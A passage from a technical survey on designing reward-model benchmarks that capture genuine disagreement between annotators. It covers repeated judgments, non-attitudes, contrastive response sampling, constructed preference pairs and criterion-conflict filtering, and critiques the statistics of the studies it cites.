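Annotators also disagree when two responses are nearly identical, because they have little to choose between. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 response pairs from six preference datasets for *Beyond the Binary*, and three annotators judged 26 of the pairs to be paraphrases. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared these estimates with the predictions of an older reward model.

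The paper's results support its claim that reward models fail on prompts with several correct answers, but not its claim that they fail on paraphrases. The correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.57 for prompts with several correct answers, compared with 0.80 for prompts with one. It was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.64 for other pairs. A designer can therefore drop paraphrases without losing a subset that was especially hard for the reward model.

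Designers can catch careless annotators by mixing in pairs with a known answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were, included pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave these pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments. Response time is a less reliable sign of carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements and found that long reading times went with lower agreement, while rereading went with higher agreement. A designer who drops quick answers and keeps slow ones may therefore get more disagreement, some of it from confusion.

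The short-story comparison shows how hard it is to rule out noise. Two readers agreed on overall preference 51.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The researchers point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but coin tosses would produce about one such pair in 60. The votes alone provide almost no evidence that the readers were doing more than guessing.

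Other evidence suggests that the disagreement is genuine. Readers typically spent about two to seven minutes on each pair, and in their written comments they emphasized different priorities, such as clarity or emotional force. In statistical models of their choices, the weights on the five criteria also differed by reader. Some readers relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while others drew on most of the criteria. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one criterion.

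This consistency is less persuasive than it looks, because a reader who made a snap decision and then favoured the same story on every question would also be consistent. The readers also couldn't declare a tie, so some of their choices may have been guesses. Showing them the same pairs again would have been a better test.

### Asking the same person again

A repeated judgment separates differences between people from inconsistency within one person. Let $q$ be the probability that a person picks response A on any one occasion. If the two choices are independent, the same person asked twice gives different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$. Two different people disagree with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ across the population. Subtracting the average of the first quantity from the second gives

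$$2\bar q(1-\bar q) - \overline{2q(1-q)} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The difference depends only on how much probabilities vary between people. In both earlier populations that gave A 60 percent of the votes, two people disagree 48 percent of the time. The difference is zero in the population where everyone leans slightly towards A, and 48 points in the one where each person always makes the same choice.

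*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small set of repeated judgments. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had earlier asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 51 of the 75 pairs (68 percent).

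A person who picks the response they favour 80 percent of the time would make the same choice on a repeated pair 68 percent of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with the same preferences and the same inconsistency would therefore disagree on 32 percent of pairs. A designer who treats every split between two annotators as genuine would count all of these as differences in taste.

The 68 percent figure slightly overstates the inconsistency, because participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from a preference to a tie counted as a change. About 18 percent of judgments in the study were ties, so someone answering at random would match the earlier choice about 41 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent.

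People who called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), while those who called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59 percent). Because of this gap, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgments, which left 291 of the 821 they had collected. That is understandable for a study that needs clear labels, but the repeats were few and came from only ten people, so chance could explain the gap. Even the slight preferences recurred more often than random answers would, and 12 of the 46 strong preferences did not recur.

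The designer of a disagreement benchmark could apply the same rule by requiring strong preferences on both sides. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, this would keep 74 of 178 split pairs from MultiPref and 69 of 147 from HelpSteer2, fewer than half of each. The designer would still need repeated judgments to check the pairs that remain. Repeating the judgments on just a random sample of pairs would give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is inconsistency.

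### Choices without a preference behind them

Some recorded choices may not express a preference at all. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on research into opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

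A constructed preference is formed while a person is answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate, although the facts are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues regard these choices as evidence about values, though weak, because they still reveal which considerations matter to the person, but they would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight.

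They propose four checks:

- Ask the same question again later. Unstable answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask it in different words. If the answer changes, the person may have constructed it from the wording.
- Swap the order of the responses. If the choice follows the position, the person may be taking a shortcut.
- Compare answers to different questions about the same value. Conflicting answers suggest that the person has no settled view.

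None of these checks shows whether two annotators understand a criterion differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass all four, as will one who always takes it to mean "informative". Detecting such differences requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in PRISM, where people scored chat responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

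These numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also based the classification largely on content, so every inconsistent score for a generic exchange counted as a non-attitude. A person whose scores change from day to day may still choose the same response each time they compare two side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier than giving an abstract judgment, and that people probably have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear.

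In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and about 17 percent of these ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain why these annotators were inconsistent, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and the inconsistency varies with the content and wording of the prompt. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because it would treat a person with no opinion and a person swayed by the wording as differing only in degree, although only the second person's answers reveal anything about values.

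Removing inconsistent annotators also changes whose opinions remain. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A designer who keeps only consistent annotators could therefore make the benchmark stricter about harm without bringing it any closer to people's real views.

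Users of a chat model often compare answers on subjects they have never thought about, and still pick one. Whether to keep these choices depends on what the benchmark is for. They belong in a test of what users will pick, provided the designer records how often each person would choose differently if asked again. But they are poor evidence of what people value, because different wording might have produced the opposite choice.

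## Choosing prompts and producing responses that can divide people

Asking people again can show that a split is genuine, but the designer first needs a prompt on which people's preferences differ and two responses that differ in that same respect.

### Prompts about contested subjects

Subjects on which people hold opposing views are an obvious source of prompts that can produce disagreement. Kirk and colleagues used such subjects in PRISM (2024), the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues later found inconsistent scores. They asked 1,500 participants around the world to discuss their values and controversial subjects with language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and judged responses from 21 models.

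Each prompt in PRISM has only one annotator, the person who wrote it. The dataset therefore records many people's preferences, but on different prompts. To learn whether two people would disagree about the same pair of responses, a designer has to show PRISM's pairs to new annotators or use a model to simulate their choices.

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play 1,586 invented users with detailed profiles. To find prompts on which those users would differ, they started with PRISM's 8,011 prompts and dropped any that lacked a question mark or were shorter than five words. They then used GPT-4 to screen the remaining questions for controversy, removing those it judged would not draw diverse opinions. This left 3,868 prompts, or 48 percent.

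These rules suit a benchmark about opinions, but they discard a lot of ordinary disagreement. They would remove "Write a toast for my brother's wedding" because it has no question mark, although people often differ about creative writing. "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" has a question mark and enough words, but a controversy check would probably remove it. People can still disagree about the answers, since one person may want a single tip and another may want numbered steps with a warning about wool. Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, can divide people on almost any prompt. A filter that uses only the prompt cannot detect this disagreement, because it depends on the lengths of the responses.

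Filtering for controversial prompts also keeps some that produce no disagreement. If someone asks whether their country should abolish its monarchy, two chat models may each give a balanced summary of the arguments. Annotators with opposite views on the monarchy can then disagree only about the wording.

### Why ordinary sampling gives similar responses

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always writes secular replies, the dataset will contain almost no pairs that could separate these two groups.

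To see how common this problem is, the researchers, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and showed each participant 20 of them. For each prompt, participants chose from four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

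Most of the prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance and individual autonomy. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant scale, and a participant's score was the average of their choices, excluding those of the default answer.

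People's scores clustered around "balanced", but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. Scores were distributed similarly across the five countries. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of participants scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

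Some of the spread among people may be noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each of these two scales. Someone who picked at random among the three selected responses would score 0.5 on average on each scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A group of such people would also cluster around "balanced", with some leaning each way, so the 41 percent figure depends partly on how consistent people's choices were. But noise cannot explain why the models' scores fell on one side, because random answers would centre on the middle.

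The evidence that matters most to a benchmark designer doesn't depend on the participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, at least one was traditional in only 15 percent of sets, averaged across models, and at least one expressed survival values in 30 percent. If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is traditional, and is the same for every prompt, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15,$$

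which gives a $p$ of about 4 percent. Only about 8 percent of random pairs would then set a traditional answer against one that is not traditional. A designer would need about 23 answers per prompt, instead of four, to have a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional answer. In practice $p$ varies from prompt to prompt, so even 23 would be too few.

A common way to add variety is to raise the temperature, which makes a model pick each next word more randomly, but this did not reliably widen the range of values. Another is to take answers from several models, which helps little when they all lean the same way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also cite Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, whose creators found that different models often gave very similar responses.

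### Asking one model for contrasting answers

They propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which including one response in a set makes similar responses less likely to join it. They implement this with a single instruction that tells one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes all four together, so it can make each one differ from those before it. The instruction doesn't name the values under test, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent.

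The researchers then tested whether the added contrast helps a model learn a preference. They made three versions of a dataset from PRISM's prompts: one with independent answers from one model, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with four answers that a single model wrote together. In each version, GPT-4o chose the answers that someone with a particular set of values would prefer, and the researchers trained chat models on these choices. Models trained on the answers written together beat their original versions about 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained on either set of independent answers.

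GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, and it had matched human labels on only 86 percent of comparisons for one scale and 78 percent for the other. This setup is acceptable for testing whether the data contain a learnable contrast, since the same judge evaluated every version, but it doesn't show that people with those values would have made the same choices.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three contrasting responses and one default response from Llama. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people divide over the same responses, which PRISM does not allow. If people split 60/40 over a pair of responses, ten annotators would all choose the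 same one less than 1 percent of the time, so such a pair would rarely be mistaken for one that people agree on.

The wording of the instruction determines what kind of disagreement the dataset can contain. Asking for diverse values does not guarantee responses of different lengths or formats. In the 15,000-person survey, the researchers asked for answers of two or three sentences, so participants could not choose a full page. A designer who wants to study brevity and completeness should ask for responses that differ in length and detail. Designers can also change the language. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English, and the researchers suggest that translating such answers back could add variety.

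### Reversing the preference with a context

A designer can also decide in advance how the two responses in a pair should differ, then write them to fit. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built an early dataset of this kind called Reasonable Preference Reversal. Each item has a prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the preferred response changes with the context.

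In one item, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of the dish, while the other covers sales and the restaurant trade. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student preparing for a business competition should prefer the second. The context about the user is given either as a criterion, which states in a sentence what the response should emphasise, or as a scenario, which describes the user's situation and from which the reader must infer what matters.

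GPT-4 Turbo generated the data through a series of prompts designed to produce labels people would agree with. The dataset has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a blind check of 100 samples, people's choices matched 97 percent of the labels when they saw a criterion and 95 percent when they saw a scenario. The researchers acknowledge that avoiding ambiguous samples made the right choice rather "easy" once the context was known.

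### Tailoring four prompts to four responses

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, put the preference into the prompt itself. They began with 3,371 prompts from public datasets on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and ended with 1,097 sets of four responses. Their method has three main steps:

1. They choose four style profiles for each prompt, and a language model writes a response to fit each one. A profile sets one of five levels for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
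2. A model reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice.
3. A model rewrites each new prompt in two other ways, which gives 12 prompts per set.

One set concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". The new prompt for a terse, highly formal response comes from someone preparing legal documents who needs a precise definition. The prompt for a casual, long-winded response comes from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

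Zhou and Li require any two profiles to be at least eight steps apart, summed across all five dimensions. Each dimension has five levels and can add at most four steps, so any two profiles must differ on at least two dimensions. The two armed-robbery profiles differ on all five and are 17 steps apart. A reward model that chooses correctly may therefore be reacting to formality, length or something else, and no pair in the benchmark tests brevity alone. The labels can also mislead, because "terse" responses average 528 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 1,117 for "verbose" ones, so many are far longer than a two-line answer.

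Two language models reviewed the responses and prompts, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20 percent of the sets by hand, but no human subjects took part in collecting the data, so the labels record which response the designers' models predicted a user would want.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of the 24 reward-model configurations tested, chose correctly on 70 percent of pairs. Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses at once, had the highest score for picking the best of four, 49 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This configuration gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16 percent of the time. All the models had open weights, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest proprietary judges would perform. Nobody has measured how often people would agree with the labels, so it is also unclear how many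 of the errors are the reward models' own.

### Writing for and against a user's rubric

PERSONA creates each pair by having GPT-4 answer a prompt without seeing a user profile and then rewrite the answer to suit one of the invented users. The benchmark always labels the rewritten answer as that user's choice, and GPT-4 picked it 96 percent of the time when playing the user. The dataset has 317,200 pairs, 200 for each of the 1,586 users.

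To check the role-playing, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the invented users. GPT-4's agreement with these people was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on the kappa scale. This suggests that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a written profile. It doesn't show whether a real person who fits the profile would choose the same answer, because the participants were role-playing too.

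*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead started from real people's questions, taken from LaMP-QA. That dataset also contains the users' earlier posts and a rubric for each question, which lists about five things the user expects the answer to cover. Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 pairs, one for each user, on arts, lifestyle and society. A different benchmark with a similar name, PersonalRewardBench, filters existing prompts for ones that suit personalisation.

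Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses with access to the user's earlier posts. For the chosen response, its instructions listed the rubric items as points to cover. For the rejected response, the instructions listed the same items as things the user did not want and should not get. The rejected response therefore deliberately avoids what the user asked for, which creates a much stronger contrast than leaving the rubric out.

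Five annotators divided the responses between them and scored each from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those that the annotators found unsatisfactory. Average rubric scores were 4.84 to 4.93 for chosen responses and 1.44 to 1.49 for rejected ones. Chosen responses also scored higher on general quality, although Ma and colleagues say that the responses in a pair differ only in how well they suit the user. Average scores for factuality, relevance and helpfulness ranged from 4.89 to 4.99 for chosen responses and from 4.30 to 4.72 for rejected ones.

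Their worked example shows why. A doctoral student bored with their project asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected response advises shifting the research towards more interesting topics but never says whether to tell the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the response that answers the question, no matter who asked it.

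Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well a reward model improves a chat model's answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They regard this as strong support, but chance could easily produce such correlations with only six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both uses.

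### Testing with the preference hidden

Scoring preference models without giving them information about what the user wants is a simple way to test whether constructed pairs could divide people. If each response is the right choice for an equal number of users, a model without this information should score about 50 percent. A much higher score means that one response tends to look better regardless of the user.

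| Benchmark | Accuracy with the preference hidden | Best accuracy with it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Preference Reversal, criteria | 49–52% | 98.5% |
| Reasonable Preference Reversal, scenarios | 49–52% | 96.2% |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% by design | 70.0% |
| Personalized RewardBench | up to 75.9% | 97.8–99.1% |

The RMGAP figure follows from its design, because each response is preferred under its own prompts and rejected under the others. In Personalized RewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72 and 76 percent without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and general standards for a good answer. They are probably right, but then many of the pairs are poor examples of disagreement, since the benchmark never identifies a user for whom the rejected response would be better.

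Writing style may also reveal some of the answers. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" identified the chosen response up to 65 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues take this low figure as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, and reward models did score about as well after another model had paraphrased all the responses. Even so, 65 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a designer should compare a model's score with both figures.

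The scores with the preference stated also need careful interpretation. The best model on Reasonable Preference Reversal had been trained on similar data from the same project. Among models without that training, the best scores were 92.5 percent with criteria and 81.1 percent with scenarios. In Personalized RewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly 100 percent with the rubric, but it had also written the responses using that rubric.

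### What a stated preference leaves out

Constructed pairs make the intended difference easy to control but can make it unrealistically large. A chat model asked the same question twice would rarely write one answer for a lawyer and another for teenagers. A reward model that can distinguish the answers in such a pair may still fail on the smaller differences between answers that users actually compare.

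The opposite problem arises when the two responses are otherwise about equally good. A model can then follow the stated preference without giving up anything it usually rewards. Pitis and colleagues ran a harder test on Chatbot Arena pairs, in which they told models that the user wanted examples of bad answers and that worse responses should score higher. A model that followed this instruction would have reversed most of the original choices. GPT-4 Turbo still matched 39 percent of them and Llama 3 8B Instruct matched 70 percent, even though these models had scored 90 and 85 percent on the reversal data with criteria. Both models are old, but the comparison shows that following a context is easier on balanced pairs than when it conflicts with general quality.

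Stating the preference also removes the disagreement from each item. Once the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, even someone who normally likes chatty explanations would say that the one for teenagers is a bad answer. The 97 percent agreement on Reasonable Preference Reversal is good evidence that its labels are right, but it also means that people rarely disagree about an item after reading its context. The benchmark therefore tests instruction-following, much like RewardBench 2's subset on precise instructions.

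An inequality from Pitis and colleagues shows what such a test leaves out. Let $z$ stand for a user's context, $p(z)$ for the share of users in that context and $\Delta_z$ for how much better response A is than B for them. The average advantage of A is $\Delta = \sum_z p(z)\Delta_z$. If a preference model's estimates of these quantities are $\hat p(z)$, $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat\Delta$, then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z)-\hat p(z)|.$$

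The first sum is the error in judging what people in a known context prefer, and the second is the error in judging how common each context is. In the pineapple example, suppose A is better by 1 for nutrition students and worse by 1 for business students, and that 80 percent of the people who send the prompt study nutrition and the rest study business. A's average advantage is 0.6. A model that predicts both groups' preferences perfectly but treats the groups as equally common will estimate that advantage as zero. Reasonable Preference Reversal supplies the contexts, and RMGAP's tailored prompts serve the same purpose, so neither benchmark can detect this mistake. Both also weight every preference equally, regardless of how many users hold it.

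A designer can keep the constructed responses and show them with the original prompt. People would see a plain question about armed robbery, with the formal definition and the chatty explanation, and choose the one they want. Their votes would show how many people prefer each response. One person's choices across several pairs could also give a model evidence of what that person likes, without the prompt stating it.

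Pitis and colleagues tried a version of this with five invented user profiles, which GPT-4 Turbo followed to make each user's choices. Their reward model predicted 53 percent of choices correctly without any information about the user, 76 percent with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices, and 80 percent with the true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo was probably more consistent than the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated only 68 percent of their choices. A model would probably need more than 32 choices from a real person to do as well.

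## Filtering by conflict between criterion scores

A designer who has a large source pool can search it for contested pairs instead of writing new ones. If every response has a score on each criterion, the search needs no further labels. The designer simulates a few users by giving each a weighting of the criteria, calculates each user's choice in every pair, and keeps the pairs on which the users disagree.

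The simplest simulated user puts all the weight on one criterion. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and response B scores 3 and 4. A user who considers only helpfulness picks A and one who considers only honesty picks B, so the filter keeps the pair. Comparing the choices of such users finds every pair on which any two weightings could disagree, because weightings can pick opposite winners only when one criterion favors A and another favors B.

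### How UltraFeedback-P selects its pairs

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* to build the dataset UltraFeedback-P. They needed examples that users disagree about to test reward models that adapt to the user. They started with about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public 2023 dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and made two versions.

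UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user. Poddar and colleagues dropped every pair on which the two users agreed, and every pair on which a tied score left either user without a preference. About 4,000 pairs remained, or 6 percent of the pool.

UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four criteria. Poddar and colleagues dropped the pairs on which all four users agreed. They then removed from each user's data the pairs in which that user scored both responses equally, which left about 7,500 pairs per user.

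### Why a model that ignores the user scores 50 percent

Suppose UF-P-2 has $N$ test pairs and both users label every one. Each pair then has two opposite labels. A model that doesn't know which user is asking gives the same answer to both, so it matches exactly one of the two labels. Over the whole test it gets $N$ of $2N$ labels right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N}{2N} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The result holds for any model, however good, that never predicts a tie, but it fails if one user supplies more labels than the other. Poddar and colleagues also made a toy dataset in which one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. One group was larger in the data, and a user-blind reward model scored 63 percent on the dog-and-cat pairs by following that group's preference.

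On UF-P-2, the user-blind model averaged 49.8 percent with GPT-2 as its base and scored 47.2 percent in a single run with Llama 2 7B. The second figure is too low for a test that meets the conditions of the proof. The model may have given both responses in some pairs the same score and been marked wrong on both users' labels. Alternatively, the test set may have contained only one user's label for some pairs while the training data contained the opposite label, so a model that memorised the training label would get the test label wrong.

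UF-P-4 has no such fixed result, because its users can split unevenly. If $k$ of the $n$ users who label a pair pick A, the best a user-blind model can do on that pair is

$$\frac{\max(k,\,n-k)}{n}.$$

This gives 50 percent when the users split two against two and 75 percent when they split three against one. If one user has a tie and the rest split two against one, it gives 67 percent. Poddar and colleagues don't say whether a tie counts as disagreement in the first filtering step. If it does, a pair on which three users pick A and the fourth has a tie stays in, and a user-blind model can get all three labels right.

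### Results on the simulated users

Poddar and colleagues' own method, variational preference learning (VPL), compresses a user's earlier choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested VPL against a method that also compares users with one another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study and base model | Reward model | Helpfulness and honesty users | All four users |
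|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | User-blind | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| | VPL | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| Choi and colleagues, Gemma 2B | User-blind | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| | VPL | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| | CoPL | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| | Separate model for each group | 64.5 | 61.5 |

The two user-blind scores in the third column differ because Choi and colleagues took their pairs from UF-P-4, which includes many on which the helpfulness and honesty users agree. Their user-blind model scored 74.5 percent on those pairs and 49.9 percent on the rest. Its average of 61.8 percent implies that the two users agree on just under half of the test pairs. VPL scored 61.1 percent overall but only 50.3 percent on the pairs where the users differ, which is no better than guessing. A designer who mixes both kinds of pair should therefore report the scores for each kind separately.

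VPL may have done so much better in the original study because the users were easier to identify. The two users in UF-P-2 disagree on every pair, so a single earlier choice reveals which user made it. Poddar and colleagues drew these choices from a fixed set of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2, few enough for a model to memorise which user picked what. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users, each with eight choices from a set of about 26,000 pairs. However, VPL still beat the user-blind models when Poddar and colleagues added noise by reversing a quarter of the earlier choices, slightly more than the inconsistency that the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest.

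With four users, accuracy has stayed near 62 percent. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original test as closely as they could and reached 61.6 percent with a Gemma 2B model. CoPL reached 62.9 percent with Gemma 7B. Choi and colleagues did no better when they used a separate model for each group, and they suspect that small models miss subtle differences between responses. Noisy GPT-4 scores could also be responsible, but they can't be equally noisy for every user, because a GPT-2 model that Poddar and colleagues trained only on the honesty user's choices predicted 77 percent of them. All of these base models are small and date from 2019 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current preference models could do.

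### Users who like or dislike a feature

Barreto and colleagues also simulated users in a way that doesn't depend on GPT-4's scores. They computed 13 features of each response, such as its length, number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each feature and picks the response with the higher total, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different users.

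They control how much the users differ instead of selecting contested pairs. Each user likes each feature with probability $p$. When $p$ is close to 1, nearly everyone likes everything and most choices agree. When $p$ is 0.5, every user has an equally likely opposite, who dislikes whatever the user likes and picks the other response on every pair without a tie. A user-blind model then has an expected accuracy of 50 percent, by the same argument as for UF-P-2, even with no pairs removed.

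Software computes the features, so the scores contain no errors of judgment. But real people rarely choose an answer because of features such as its adverbs. Many of the dataset's users also have preferences that no admissible weighting can represent, since a weighting can ignore a criterion but cannot count it against a response. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can infer an arbitrary rule from someone's choices. Barreto and colleagues' model predicted about 70 percent of a new user's choices from ten earlier ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in the prompt, did no better than chance.

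### Human labels for each criterion

*Multi-Crit*, the benchmark for judges of prompts with images, replaces the model's scores with human judgments. Its researchers generated 3,538 response pairs with 11 models and filtered them in three steps:

1. They removed most pairs in which one response was much longer than the other, keeping length ratios of roughly 0.7 to 1.4.
2. On reasoning tasks, they kept only pairs in which both answers were correct or both were wrong.
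3. They dropped pairs on which three strong judge models all preferred the same response.

Nine doctoral students in computer science then compared the 707 remaining pairs on one criterion at a time, with three annotators for each pair. Open-ended tasks had five criteria, including completeness, creativity and clarity, and reasoning tasks had another five, including logic and conciseness. The researchers kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. They then favoured pairs on which the criteria conflicted. The finished benchmark has 425 prompts, of which 315 have conflicting criteria.

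This procedure removes most disagreement about how the responses compare on a single criterion and leaves disagreement that differences in how people weight the criteria could explain. The 315 pairs are a large collection, given that Pan and colleagues found only 23 comparable pairs in MultiPref. But the annotators never chose an overall winner, so the benchmark doesn't show whether people would disagree about which response is better overall. The length filter also removes the clearest trade-offs between brevity and completeness, such as a two-line answer against a full page.

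The main measure is pluralistic accuracy, the share of prompts on which a judge matches the human label on every criterion. If $X$ is the set of prompts, $C_x$ the criteria with a label for prompt $x$, $y_{x,c}$ the human label on criterion $c$ and $\hat y_{x,c}$ the judge's, then

$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_{x,c} = y_{x,c} \text{ for every } c \in C_x\right],$$

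where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Trade-off sensitivity covers only the prompts on which the human labels conflict. A judge gets credit for a prompt if it picks different winners on at least one pair of criteria on which the human labels conflict. In practice, a judge fails only by picking the same winner on every criterion. Conflict matching is stricter, giving credit for each pair of conflicting criteria only if the judge gets both winners right.

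| Measure | Best score, open-ended | Best score, reasoning | Coin tosses on three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | 32.8% (o4-mini) | 53.2% (o4-mini) | 12.5% |
| Trade-off sensitivity | 66.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.4% (GPT-4o) | 75% |
| Conflict matching | 44.9% (GPT-4o) | 65.8% (o4-mini) | 25% |

Ordinary errors on single criteria account for much of the low pluralistic accuracy, from which the researchers conclude that judges struggle to follow several criteria. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini was right about 70 percent of the time on a single criterion, and the average prompt has 3.3 criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30 percent of prompts, close to the 33 percent it scored.

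Trade-off sensitivity is harder to interpret, because a judge that chose at random on each of three criteria would score 75 percent. A high score therefore proves little unless the judge also does well on conflict matching. A low score shows that a judge tends to pick one response and then prefer it on every criterion. UnifiedReward, a judge trained from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected a trade-off on 17 percent of the open-ended prompts with conflicts, compared with 36 percent for the original model. The 25 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better on all three measures.

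### How common conflict is in existing datasets

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured conflict between pairs of criteria. They first removed every response pair with a tie on either criterion, then computed

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with opposite winners on the two criteria}}{\text{pairs with a winner on both criteria}}.$$

They applied this to UltraFeedback and to HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which people scored responses from 0 to 4.

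| Dataset | Helpfulness compared with | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | 22.6% |
| HelpSteer | Brevity (verbosity reversed) | 77.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 16.4% |
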